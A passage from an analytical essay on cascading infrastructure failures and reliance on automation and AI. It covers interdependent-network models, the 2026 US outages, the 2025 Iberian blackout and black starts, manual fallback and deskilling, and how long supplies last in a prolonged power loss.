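The alarm program controlled nothing, so, like a forecasting tool, it would have been fairly safe to lose if anyone had noticed. An AI system that only advises staff can do similar harm if it fails without their noticing, even if it is simple and has no authority. But the alarm failure would not have blacked out New York without the trees, the missed telephone warnings and a relay setting that treated a heavy load as a fault.

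### Why the blackout stopped where it did

Most of eastern North America kept its power during the cascade. This was partly because swings in voltage and current weaken as they travel, and far enough away they were too small to trip the next relay. To the south and west, denser networks of higher-voltage lines could absorb the surge.

Elsewhere the grid split into islands, areas cut off from their neighbours that supply their own power. Canada's Maritime provinces and most of New England separated and kept running, as did a part of upstate New York with large hydroelectric stations on the Niagara and St Lawrence rivers. An island stays powered only if its generation matches its demand, so automatic relays in some areas cut off customers within seconds to restore the balance. Where the shortage was too large, as in much of Ontario, the island lost power anyway. Quebec was almost entirely unaffected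 because it exchanges power with its neighbours through equipment that converts alternating current to direct current and back, which disturbances do not easily cross.

Conventional automatic protection limited the blackout without human approval. Minutes earlier, the same kind of equipment had helped to spread it. A relay protects a line by disconnecting it, but whether this also protects the grid depends on what happens to the power the line was carrying.

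### When two networks need each other

In 2003 the failure mostly stayed within one network, the power grid. The collapse scenario needs failures to spread from power to telecommunications, water, fuel and payments, and perhaps back again. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, published by Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues in *Nature* in 2010, is the best-known mathematical treatment of this. It was motivated by Italy's blackout in September 2003. According to the paper, failing power stations disabled communications nodes, which then disabled more power stations.

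The model has two networks, which can represent power stations and communication hubs. Each has the same very large number of nodes, linked at random, with an average of k links per node within its own network. Each power station is also paired with its own hub, and if either fails, the other fails too.

The failure then runs as follows:

1. Some fraction of the power stations fail at random. Call the fraction that survives p.
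2. The loss of those stations breaks up the power network. Only stations still joined to the largest connected cluster keep working, and the stranded ones fail.
3. Every hub whose station has failed now fails as well.
4. The communications network breaks up in its turn, and hubs outside its largest cluster fail.
5. Stations that depended on those hubs fail, and the process returns to step 2 until nothing more changes.

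For a single network without partners, the fraction P of nodes that still work at the end satisfies

P = p(1 − e^(−kP))

The term e^(−kP) is the probability that none of a node's neighbours connects it to the working cluster. So a node works if it survived the initial failure and at least one neighbour connects it. In the coupled pair, both the node and its partner need a connection, so the bracket appears twice:

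P = p(1 − e^(−kP))²

This change makes the pair collapse suddenly, whereas the single network shrinks gradually. When P is small, the bracket is roughly kP. In the single network, the right-hand side is then about pkP, which can sustain a small cluster as long as pk is greater than 1. As p falls, the working cluster therefore shrinks gradually and disappears when p reaches 1/k. In the pair, the right-hand side is about pk²P², which falls much faster than P does, so a small cluster cannot sustain itself. The pair therefore keeps either a large working cluster or none, and it keeps one only if p is at least about 2.4554/k.

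Take k = 4. A single network fails completely only when p is down to 0.25, after it has lost 75% of its nodes. The pair fails when p falls below about 0.614, after the first network has lost less than 39%. Solving the equations for several sizes of initial failure gives these results:

| Nodes lost at the start | Still working, single network | Still working, coupled pair |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
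| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 40% | 53% | 0% |
| 74% | 2% | 0% |

At 38% the pair is damaged but works. Two more percentage points destroy it.

Losses in that last failure slow down before the collapse becomes total, so a slowdown does not show that the worst is over. With 40% of the power stations gone at the start, the share still working, measured in each network alternately, falls from 53% to 43%, 39%, 36% and 34%. The losses per round shrink to about 1.4 percentage points around the eighth round. Then they grow again, and by the fifteenth round nothing works.

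Buldyrev and colleagues also found that two networks that depend on each other are more fragile under random failure when they have a few highly connected nodes and many poorly connected ones. The same mixture makes a single network more robust, because random failures mostly miss the few important nodes. But when two networks are coupled, an important node in one can depend on an unimportant node in the other, so losing a minor telephone exchange may take out a major power station.

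### Electricity does not follow the graph

Power engineers object that electricity doesn't behave like this. In the model, a station works as long as some path joins it to the main cluster. In a real grid, current divides among all available lines according to their resistance, so when one line fails, the extra load may overload a distant line while leaving nearby ones unaffected. The model tracks only connections, so it can't represent overloads like the one that tripped the Sammis–Star line, which was still connected at both ends.

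In *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?* (2010), Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack compared measures based only on how a grid's parts are connected with a model that calculates power flows. They found that the simpler measures can mislead planners about where a grid is weak.

In *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* (2017), Korkali, Veneman and colleagues joined a more realistic grid model to a communications network that could help operators control a cascade, for instance by reducing load in the right places. Tighter coupling made the grid safer in all but their most extreme case, although it made things worse in the simpler model of the Buldyrev type. The results differ because losing a communications hub shuts down a power station in the simpler model, while in the more realistic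 one it usually means that the station can no longer receive advice, and a working hub can prevent a blackout.

The Italian example is also weaker than the *Nature* paper suggests, because the blackout can be explained without failing communications. According to the European grid operators' investigation, a Swiss line touched a tree, a second line overloaded, and Italy suddenly lost the imports it was relying on. The frequency of its grid then fell until the generators disconnected.

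In 2010, Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin, from the same group, showed that the abrupt collapse can become a gradual decline if only some nodes depend on the other network. For k = 4, with both networks losing the same share of nodes at the start, the collapse is abrupt when more than half the nodes have such a dependence. Below half, the pair weakens gradually, as a single network does. Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht used a different model in 2012, in which nodes pass on excess load, and found that some connection between networks is better than none. A few links let one network absorb its neighbour's excess load, but too many let large failures spread from the neighbour.

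We therefore cannot treat 2.4554/k as the breaking point of a national grid. But the criticism does not undermine the point that batteries, local controls and other ways of operating alone remove dependences between systems, at least for a while. A telephone mast with eight hours of battery can keep working through a power cut, and a substation that can follow fixed rules without a data link can keep working when the telephones fail. An operator who replaces local rules with a learned model in a distant data centre restores a dependence, and can move the system from the gradual regime towards the abrupt one without any equipment having failed.

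### The outages of November 2026

In mid-November 2026, several American services failed within about a week, including Microsoft's email, the air traffic control network and three large banks. Tangermann (2026), in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, adds Apple's App Store, United Airlines and the classified communications network of the National Security Agency (NSA). Many people suspected a single cause because so many services failed at once.

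Microsoft's services failed first, at around noon on Thursday 12 November. *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage* (Spiker, 2026) summarises the account of Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive. A software change that Microsoft began rolling out in July had run worldwide for more than three months without trouble. It contained a bug that was worse on newer machines with more processing cores, and Microsoft had tested it mainly on less powerful ones. When traffic rose while server capacity was reduced, more than 80% of the servers in a key network gateway stopped responding. Users in 74 countries and territories reported problems within about an hour, and email began returning to normal on Friday. *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (Endicott, 2026) reports that a system meant to contain such failures also failed.

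On that Friday, 13 November, at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, radar and communications became unstable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude flights across the United States. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures nationwide "out of an abundance of caution", according to its *Nationwide Ground Stop*. Traffic resumed at 8:15 p.m., after the longest nationwide halt since the attacks of 11 September 2001. The FAA counted about 12,462 cancelled flights, though Hanson's *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (2026) reports the agency's warning that the ground stop did not directly cause all of them.

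The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, gave Congress a fuller explanation on 1 December, according to Salina Post's *Kan. Congresswoman grills FAA boss on nationwide groundstop* (2026). A technician was installing a router at a remote site in El Dorado, Arkansas, as part of a move from copper wire to optical fibre. An attempt in October had failed, and this time the router again would not configure properly because of an undetected fault in the fibre line. The technician "ultimately forced it through", which set off a flood of messages over a backup copper line. The flood spread across the network and overwhelmed older routers, and controllers saw the effects on both their primary and backup lines. Having two sets of lines protected against a broken cable, but the flood could reach both.

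The companies involved dispute parts of this. L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, blames an incompatibility between two types of router and says it has asked a manufacturer to change its software. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which makes the new routers, says its device worked as the installer had configured it and that nobody has asked it to change its software. Sheldon Jacobson, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, told reporters that nobody involved has an interest in saying what really happened, because lawsuits are coming.

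If L3Harris is right, the ground stop shows a drawback of the standard advice for avoiding common-cause failures, which is to use equipment from different makers. This protects a network against a bug in any one maker's equipment, but it also creates points where two designs have to communicate, and a mismatch at one of these can start a cascade. Engineers had installed the same kind of router at least 68 times before without disrupting air traffic.

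### Did they share a cause?

The White House said on 18 November that it had no indication of a coordinated cyberattack. EconoTimes' *U.S. Outages Test System Resilience as Officials Reject Coordinated Attack* (2026) reports that President Trump called the outages "individual events". Nothing published suggests that one outage caused another. Microsoft's email failure did not cause the air traffic control failure, so there was no cascade between these organisations, although Microsoft and the FAA each had one internally.

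A looser common cause, hurried security repairs, is more plausible. AI models have become very good at finding security flaws in old software, and organisations are rushing to fix them before attackers use them. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said in the same White House statement that organisations were taking systems offline for these repairs, and that some had not restarted properly when control passed between connected systems. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner linked botched repairs to the NSA's outage and to those that week at Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase. Bank of America had by then hired 1,000 contractors, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff, to fix flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed.

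The *Washington Sun* reported that bank chiefs and the NSA had told Congress that AI patches caused the outages. Crosscheck's fact-check, *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress AI Patches Caused the Outages?* (2026), found that the story rests on three anonymous sources and conflicts with official explanations from the FAA, JPMorgan and the NSA. Six days later, Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, said on the record that real-time AI security patching was behind the recent banking glitches, as *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (Betz, 2026) reports. A bank's chief executive would rather blame new defences than old neglect, but Moynihan was also admitting that the bank's own repairs had broken things. The evidence is fairly good for Bank of America and disputed for JPMorgan and the NSA.

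Rushed security fixes are not the published explanation for either of the two biggest failures. The ground stop came from replacing copper wire, and Microsoft traced its outage to a change made in July. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, did say that the company now has to find fixes and deploy them "instantaneously", where it once tested more carefully. But *Why AI Is Likely to Lead, Indirectly, to More Tech Outages* (Barmann, 2026) also reports that he attributed the outage itself to a "latent bug" and a "perfect storm" of events. Headlines saying that AI caused the outages are therefore overstated, and none of the published explanations involves an AI system that was running infrastructure and stopped.

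*Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026) quotes a column by John Herrman of *New York* magazine, who thought the cluster was probably a "lumpy coincidence". The outages could have clustered by chance even if a common cause had made each of them more likely. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the country normally has 12 major outages a year, at random times. The chance that some week in a given year has four or more is about 0.5%. If hurried repairs triple the rate to 36 a year, the chance rises to about 25%, though each outage is still a separate accident. In this example, a shared pressure makes such a cluster about fifty times more likely without any shared component, so an investigator who looked only for a common piece of software would find nothing.

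Using different software protects two banks from a shared bug, but both are still exposed if they lack time to test repairs. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that staff can't always test every update fully, because attackers can exploit a known flaw while they wait. He compares updating to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is disruptive but better than letting it fall, and expects the number of repairs to peak and then fall. Until then, organisations that back one another up could at least avoid making large changes on the same day. Even careful staging can miss a fault, since Microsoft's faulty change ran for three months before conditions triggered the failure.

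### What keeps a failure small

Separating a damaged part from the rest is the most direct way to stop a cascade, but it requires speed and judgement. In 2003, relays separated regions of the grid in seconds, using rules that engineers had set years before. In 2026, the air traffic network stabilised only after investigators identified two sites, in Arkansas and Texas, as sources of the flood and L3Harris blocked them. Departures waited for more than four hours.

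Islanding can also leave an area short of power. An area with 3,000 megawatts of demand and only 2,400 megawatts of its own generation must cut off a fifth of its demand almost immediately when it separates, or the whole area will black out. Areas that have come to rely on imported electricity because it is cheap have less generation of their own to fall back on.

Spare capacity gives people time to respond to a failure. Grid operators plan so that the loss of any one line or generator leaves nothing else overloaded, and after such a loss they are supposed to adjust the system so that it could survive another. In the example of the three lines, this means running each at no more than 267 megawatts, so that two can carry the whole 800 if one fails. The owner pays for capacity that stands idle nearly every day of the year, so it is tempting to let software use up that margin by predicting precisely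 when the lines can safely carry more. The rule also works only if operators know when they have lost a line or generator, and FirstEnergy's operators did not know.

Neither islanding nor spare capacity protects systems that share a flaw. Two regional grids might disconnect from each other completely and still fail at the same time if both had installed the same learned controller and the same bad update. To be independent, a backup needs its own software, supplier, power and data link. A backup that meets only some of these conditions is still worth having because it protects against some failures. FirstEnergy's second server in 2003 would have been a sound precaution against a broken machine, but it loaded the same stalled program as the first.

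## Can people take over when the automation stops?

If the backup computer fails too, as FirstEnergy's did in 2003, people have to do the work themselves. They have sometimes done it well. In 2015 Ukrainian crews restored power within hours by operating switches by hand, and in 2019 a Norwegian company kept making aluminium after hackers locked its computers. But some tasks are too fast or too numerous for people to do, however many are available, and the rest require equipment, staff and telephones that a company may have given up years earlier to save money.

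### What manual operation takes

Suppose a water company has 60 pumping stations, which a program in a central control room switches on and off. If the program stops, workers need a manual switch at each pump. Old pumps usually have one. Newer equipment may accept commands only over the data network, and then even a skilled worker can't run it by hand.

The company also needs enough people. Keeping one person at a station day and night takes about five employees, because a week has 168 hours and each employee works about 35 of them. Sixty stations would therefore need about 300 people. A company that has run its stations remotely for twenty years might have 40 field staff. They could staff eight stations continuously, or drive round all sixty and control them crudely.

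Those staff need telephones or radios, since a person standing beside a pump can't see the level of a tank several miles away. They also need time. If the tank takes ten hours to empty, somebody can drive to the pump, start it and come back in the evening to turn it off, but if it takes ten minutes, somebody has to stay at the pump.

An operator who is short of people or time can reduce the load. Air traffic controllers accept fewer flights when they lose equipment, and a grid operator can disconnect factories. Manual operation therefore usually delivers less than the automation did, and staff have to choose which customers to keep supplying.

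### Tasks beyond human speed or scale

People could not take over some automated jobs, because the work is too fast or there is too much of it. A protective relay has to detect a short circuit and disconnect the line in roughly a tenth of a second, which is less time than a person needs to react to a warning light. A large internet router forwards many millions of packets of data every second. In its 2024 financial year Visa processed about 234 billion payments, or some 640 million a day. A clerk who approved one a minute for eight hours would get through 480, so Visa would need more than 1.3 million clerks on duty every day. Shoppers who had cash could use that instead.

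Conventional automation does most of these tasks, and it could survive the loss of AI. Staff would then have to take over only the slower decisions that engineers used to make by telephone, such as which power stations to run over the next hour. But if a grid operator has also given the fast work to learned models and removed the fixed-rule devices, no number of staff could do that work.

Engineers have good reasons to keep those devices. INESC TEC's *Retrospective and Lessons from a blackout* (2025), a position paper from a Portuguese research institute, points out that severe grid disturbances are too rare to provide much data for training AI. These disturbances also develop within milliseconds to seconds, sometimes faster than a modern AI model can compute an answer.

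### Ukraine, Norsk Hydro and CrowdStrike

On 23 December 2015 hackers cut off substations belonging to three regional electricity distributors in Ukraine, and about 225,000 customers lost power. The distributors stopped relying on their control computers and sent crews out by road to close the switches by hand, which restored power in one to six hours. But Kim Zetter reported in *Wired* in March 2016 that the control centres were still not fully working more than two months after the attack, so the distributors needed months of extra labour.

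This is probably the best evidence that people can take over a piece of critical infrastructure, but the crews had two advantages. Their substations had manual switches, but experts told Zetter that many American control systems have no manual backup. The power stations and the high-voltage grid were also running normally, so electricity was available as soon as a crew closed a switch.

Norsk Hydro, one of the world's largest aluminium producers, had to work without many of its computers from 19 March 2019, after criminals encrypted them and demanded a ransom. According to Hydro, four of its five business areas kept production close to normal by using manual procedures that took a lot of labour. Security Affairs' *Norsk Hydro estimates losses between $35M* reports that the fifth area, which presses aluminium into shapes such as window frames, ran at about half its usual capacity on the Friday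 after the attack. It then recovered to 70–80%, except for its building-products unit, which had almost completely halted.

The first week cost Hydro between 300 and 350 million Norwegian kroner ($35 million to $41 million), and the company expected its computers to take weeks or more to recover fully, according to Claims Journal's *Initial Loss from Norsk Hydro’s Cyber Attack May Exceed $40 Million* (2019). Staff checked every computer and server, and rebuilt the encrypted ones from backups. Hydro later put the total cost at about 800 million kroner, and BTW Media found that insurers paid 712 million over two years. Working from paper went much better at the smelters than at the pressing plants, perhaps because a smelter makes much the same metal every day while a pressing plant handles thousands of different orders.

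CrowdStrike released a faulty software update on 19 July 2024 and a corrected version 78 minutes later, according to uinat (2025). But many of the computers that had crashed could not start up far enough to download the correction, as IBM's *Recent CrowdStrike outage* explains. A technician had to start each one in a restricted mode, change the faulty software and restart the computer.

If a hospital group had 10,000 crashed computers and 50 technicians, and each repair took 15 minutes, the technicians would need 50 hours, or more than six full shifts, to apply a correction that already existed. In practice, tools that automated part of the work helped with most machines, but Dark Reading reports that some healthcare organisations were left with devices on which those tools probably would not work. More than 97% of the Windows machines running CrowdStrike's software were online again by the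 following Wednesday evening, according to CBS News' *CrowdStrike says more than 97% of Windows sensors are back online*, and about 99% by 29 July, according to Communications of the ACM. The insurance services company Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest American companies lost more than $5 billion in total.

Delta Air Lines had one of the slowest recoveries and cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. It had pilots, telephones and planes that could fly, but the program that matches crews to flights couldn't catch up with all the changes, and staff couldn't do the matching by hand quickly enough.

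### Twenty-seven seconds in Spain

In the Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025, people had almost no chance to prevent the final collapse, but they did much of the recovery work. More than 50 million people in Spain and Portugal lost power. A panel of 49 experts set up by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, concluded that many interacting factors caused the blackout (summarised in ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, 2026).

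The immediate problem was high voltage. Lightly loaded power lines raise a grid's voltage. Operators lower it with generators and coils called shunt reactors, both of which can absorb reactive power. In the half hour before the blackout, operators in Spain and France had calmed two episodes in which power swung back and forth across the grid. They did this partly by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, which also raised the voltage.

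At 12:32, only about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected. Operators had disconnected some of the reactors a few minutes earlier, when voltage was low. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), staff had to connect the unconnected reactors by hand and could not do it in time. Insurance Journal's *Spain Reveals Details of Chain Reaction That Caused Outage* (2025) reports that Portugal's operator had agreed to reduce the flow of power between the two countries, but not before 12:45, and that the quickest available thermal power station needed about 90 minutes to warm up.

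At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected as protection against high voltage, and the grid lost 355 megawatts of generation. The power plants behind the transformer had been absorbing reactive power, so voltage rose further when they disconnected. At 12:33:16 another 727 megawatts disconnected in Badajoz, and 928 megawatts followed in several provinces over the next two seconds. Spain and Portugal lost synchronisation with the rest of the European grid at 12:33:19. The alternating-current lines to France disconnected two seconds later, and by 12:33:24 the Iberian grid had collapsed, 27 seconds after the transformer disconnected.

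During the blackout in Spain on 28 April 2025, automatic defences worked as designed but could not stop the grid from collapsing. They disconnected customers to make up for lost generation, which is the right response to a shortage of power. *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), the grid operator Red Eléctrica's own account, explains that in this case disconnecting customers also raised the voltage.

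According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, one of the panel's remedies is to switch shunt reactors automatically. This would be conventional automation, and it makes sense because manual switching was the slow step. A society can therefore reduce its risk of a blackout by automating more, provided that the people who will have to deal with the next one stay in practice.

### How to restart a dead grid

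Most power stations need electricity to start, because they have pumps, fans and control systems to run. Engineers therefore begin a black start with generators that need no outside supply. Hydroelectric stations are well suited to this. A battery or a small diesel engine can open the gates, and the water then turns the turbine. A typical black start goes as follows:

1. Staff open switches across the dead grid, so that the first generator will not have to supply a whole city at once.
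2. They start one generator and use it to power a line to a nearby substation.
3. They connect a small group of customers, wait for the generator to adjust, and connect another.
4. They send power to a larger station so that it can start too.
5. When two such islands are steady, they match the timing of their alternating currents and join them.

In Portugal, staff connected customers in steps of about 5 megawatts at first, then 10 and 30, according to INESC TEC. They had to go slowly because a small island has few heavy spinning machines to steady it. If demand suddenly exceeds generation by ΔP megawatts, the frequency f of the grid starts to change at a rate of

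df/dt = −50 × ΔP / (2 × H × S)

Here 50 is the normal European frequency in hertz, and S is the combined capacity of the running generators in megawatts (strictly, megavolt-amperes). H is how many seconds the energy stored in their rotation could supply that capacity. For a single generator with S = 100 and H = 3, a step of 5 megawatts makes the frequency fall by about 0.4 hertz per second, which gives the generator time to respond. A step of 30 megawatts makes it fall by 2.5 hertz per second. After one second, the frequency would be down to 47.5 hertz, around the level at which generators may disconnect, and the island could go dark again. With 3,000 megawatts of generators running, a 30-megawatt step would lower the frequency by only 0.08 hertz per second, so restoration speeds up as the island grows.

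Within two weeks of the blackout, ENTSO-E (2025) published the times of the main steps. The table adds a count of the electrical islands in Spain from Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025), INESC TEC's figure for the evening, and Red Eléctrica's (2025) figure for the next morning.

| Time | Step | Since the collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 12:44 | A line from France brings power to Spain | 11 minutes |
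| 13:04 | Morocco reconnects to Spain | 31 minutes |
| By about 13:30 | Several Spanish hydroelectric stations begin black starts | 1 hour |
| 15:30 | Spain has eight islands running | 3 hours |
| 16:11 | The first Portuguese station succeeds, after failed attempts | 3 hours 38 minutes |
| 17:26 | A second Portuguese station succeeds | 4 hours 53 minutes |
| 18:36 | A line from Spain brings power to Portugal | 6 hours |
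| 22:00 | Spain is meeting 43% of its demand | 9½ hours |
| 00:22 | Portugal finishes restoring its high-voltage grid | 12 hours |
| 04:00 | Spain finishes restoring its high-voltage grid | 15½ hours |
| 07:00 | Spain is meeting 99.95% of its demand | 18½ hours |

The Government of Spain's *Non-confidential version of the report of the committee for the analysis* (2025) puts the end of the restoration at 14:36 that afternoon, 26 hours after the collapse. ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* reports that Klaus Kaschnitz, one of the panel's two leaders, called the recovery "quite rapid".

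The blackout still lasted long enough to kill people. The encyclopaedia article *2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* reports at least seven deaths in Spain, including three members of one family whose faulty generator probably filled their home with carbon monoxide. It also cites an estimate of €1.6 billion in losses.

### If every neighbour is dark

Spain was receiving electricity from France within 11 minutes of the collapse. If a shared flaw had also blacked out France and Morocco, Spain would have had to begin by restarting power stations without outside electricity (a black start), as Portugal did. Portugal's first successful black start came more than three and a half hours after the collapse.

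Spain's own attempts to restart its grid were not reliable either. According to Power Magazine, islands, the sections of grid that crews restart separately, failed in Galicia, eastern Asturias, Cantabria, the Levante, Toledo and Andalusia, and crews had to bring in power from neighbouring zones. In South Australia in 2016, both power stations contracted to restart the state's grid failed to do so, and operators used electricity from neighbouring Victoria. Grid operators are evidently worse at restarting without outside power than their plans assume, and the electricity available from neighbouring areas has hidden this weakness.

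However, a grid can recover without help from its neighbours. Puerto Rico has no electrical connection to any neighbour, and its whole grid went down on 16 April 2025, twelve days before Spain's. Operators restored power to nearly all of its more than 1.4 million customers within about two days. Puerto Rico's grid is small and its operators had experience from several earlier blackouts, so a large country that had never restarted its grid might take longer. Even so, if grids across a whole continent shut down without being damaged, they would probably recover over days, starting with areas that have hydroelectric stations.

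Telephones could fail before then. Mobile masts in Portugal had batteries for between two and eight hours, according to INESC TEC's *The blackout that left millions unreachable across the Iberian Peninsula*. Masts with two-hour batteries would therefore have stopped working at about 14:30, before either Portuguese black start had succeeded. Those with eight-hour batteries would have stopped at about 20:30, almost four hours before Portugal finished restoring its high-voltage grid. *How Spain's Mobile Networks Performed During the Iberian Grid Collapse* (Kehoe, 2025) describes a late wave of failures in Spain as masts with batteries for four to six hours ran out. Kehoe (2025) also found, in *From Vulnerability to Resilience*, that one Portuguese mobile operator lost up to 90% of its users and that its disruption lasted more than 24 hours.

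The national grid operators' voice systems kept working, but those of some power stations and local distribution companies failed, which slowed the restoration. The problem is worse when automation has stopped too, because opening a distant switch, which a computer would do over a private data line, now requires two people to talk to each other. If they can't reach each other, somebody has to drive to the site and back while the traffic lights are out.

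During the blackout, mobile companies kept some service running by going back to older technologies that use less power and let each mast cover a larger area, so they had fewer masts to power. Calls and text messages were still possible in much of Portugal, though the network had little capacity and many attempts failed. The panel wants grid operators and important power stations to have at least 24 hours of independent voice communication. That would have been enough for the Iberian blackout, but might not be for one in which every neighbouring grid had also lost power. After 24 hours, crews would have to recharge batteries or deliver diesel to keep the communication systems running.

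### Does relying on automation erode skill?

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation takes away the routine work through which operators learn and practise, but they are still expected to take over when something goes wrong. They then need more skill than before but have had less practice. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on this kind of skill loss when they say that dependence on AI will become irreversible.

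Recent evidence comes from medicine. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system for doctors who examine the bowel with a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. The system marks suspicious areas on the screen, and the centres used it in some examinations but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

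Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterwards the figure was 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The difference is 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, according to HMP Global Learning Network. The odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower after adjusting for patients' age and sex. Marcin Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result was a surprise, and speculated that doctors had come to rely on the AI too much.

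AI may not be the whole explanation, because the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used it. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London urged caution about blaming AI alone. The centres carried out 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI, so the doctors may simply have been busier. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients in the second period, a lower share than they had found without it in the first, which suggests that the patients or the working conditions had changed too.

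There is also some evidence against deskilling. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* reports a "reassuring signal" from a study by Okumura and colleagues of doctors who used similar software. The same AI system might strengthen or weaken doctors' skills, depending on whether they use it to learn from what they missed or to avoid looking themselves.

Even if AI caused the whole drop in Poland, the doctors still found about four-fifths as many patients with adenomas as before. The drop matters a great deal to a patient whose growth they missed, but a waterworks whose staff were four-fifths as good as their predecessors would probably still deliver water. The collapse scenario requires staff who can't do the job at all. That might happen more because skilled staff retire than because they forget. The 19 doctors in the study had each done more than 2,000 examinations, but someone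 who joins a control room ten years after AI has taken over may never learn to do the job without it.

Research on pilots suggests that people who rely on automation lose the ability to track what is happening and decide what to do before they lose the ability to work the controls. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the controls fairly well, even those who seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising that an instrument had failed.

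If the same is true of control rooms, staff would remember how to close a switch but be less sure which one to close, and this is the kind of judgement that learned models would take over. In some emergencies, grid operators also have less time than a doctor does to work out what is happening. In 2009 the autopilot of Air France flight 447 disconnected over the Atlantic after ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors. The crew misunderstood what the aircraft was doing, and it hit the sea less than four and a half minutes later, killing all 228 people on board.

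The evidence on power grids is less direct. Operators almost never do a black start for real, and several failed in 2025, but faulty equipment explains at least part of that. Spain's ambulance services are a clearer example. Some still had old VHF radios, which do not depend on the mobile network, but staff rarely used them and many were unfamiliar with them when the blackout came.

### Restarting the software instead

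A strong objection to the scenario is that people may not have to manage without the software for long, because engineers can often restart it. A learned model is stored in one or more files, so switching it off does not erase what it has learned. Engineers with a clean copy, a working computer and a data connection could have it running again within minutes or hours.

Restarting a program does not restart the service it controls, though. Spain's grid operator kept its control systems throughout the blackout and still needed more than 15 hours to restore its high-voltage grid. If a learned controller failed for two minutes and the grid collapsed in that time, engineers might have the controller working again long before the grid. They might also have to rebuild the grid by hand before using the controller, because a model that had learned from a healthy grid might not have been trained on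 one split into dozens of small islands, with data missing.

Engineers may also need the program to restore power but need power to restart the program. A utility can avoid this by keeping a copy of the program on its own computers, powered by its own generator, and by writing down a black-start procedure that does not use the program. A utility that rents the program from a distant data centre has to wait for the data centre and the telephone network to recover, and then for its turn among everyone else trying to reconnect.

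Restarting also helps less after anything worse than an ordinary fault. After an attack, engineers first have to check that the backups are clean, which is partly why Hydro needed weeks to recover. If the flaw is in the model, older versions may share it, and training a new one could take months. After a deliberate shutdown, even a perfect backup is useless, so people might have to manage by hand for longer than Ukraine's distributors did, perhaps without the switches Ukraine had, or crews who knew how to use them.

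## How long would water, fuel and food last?

If a rich country lost electricity everywhere, mobile phones would fail within hours, and taps in many towns would run dry within about a day. Shops would run short of food in a few days, but the world's grain stores would last for months. Communications and water would therefore need to be restored first. Harvests would be at risk only if the outage lasted so long that farmers had to plant without fertiliser or diesel.

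A simple formula gives the deadline for any one store:

days left = stock ÷ (daily use − daily resupply)

A stock runs out only if people use more than they receive, and the time it lasts is the stock divided by the yearly shortfall. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) estimates that after a lasting worldwide power failure, the diesel stored above ground would be equivalent to 147 million tonnes of oil. Farms use about 111 million tonnes of oil products a year. If farms got all the diesel and refineries made no more, it would last 147 ÷ 111 = 1.32 years, or 483 days. If a few refineries still made 30 million tonnes a year, it would last 147 ÷ (111 − 30) = 1.81 years, or about 660 days. But the world normally burns roughly 1,400 million tonnes of diesel a year, mostly in lorries, and at that rate the stock would last about 38 days. Farmers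 would therefore have fuel for the next harvest only if rationing began almost at once.

The formula should include only stock that people can reach. Filling stations keep their fuel in underground tanks and need electricity to pump it out. Four days after Hurricane Sandy hit the New York area in 2012, the US Energy Information Administration found that about two-thirds of the area's filling stations had no petrol for sale. Some had run out, and others had petrol but no power.

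### From hours to a year

The figures below come from several countries and vary in quality. *What happens during a blackout* (2011), by Petermann and colleagues, is a report for the German parliament. *When Trucks Stop, America Stops* (2006) is by the American Trucking Associations, a lobby group that benefits if lorries seem indispensable. The water-tank figure is a design rule from *Recommended Standards for Water Works*, a guide shared by ten American states, and the pharmacy figures are legal minimums.

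| Time | What runs out | Where | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 hours | Batteries on mobile phone masts | Portugal | INESC TEC |
| About 1 day | Water in a town's tanks, once the pumps stop | United States | *Recommended Standards for Water Works* |
| About 1 day | Fuel for hospital generators, at the minimum | Germany | Petermann and colleagues |
| 1–2 days | Fuel at most filling stations, without deliveries | United States | American Trucking Associations |
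| 2–3 days | Many groceries | United States | American Trucking Associations |
| 1 week | Medicines in pharmacies | Germany | Pharmacy regulations |
| 2 weeks | Medicines at wholesalers | Germany | Medicines law |
| 2–4 weeks | Chemicals for treating drinking water | United States | American Trucking Associations |
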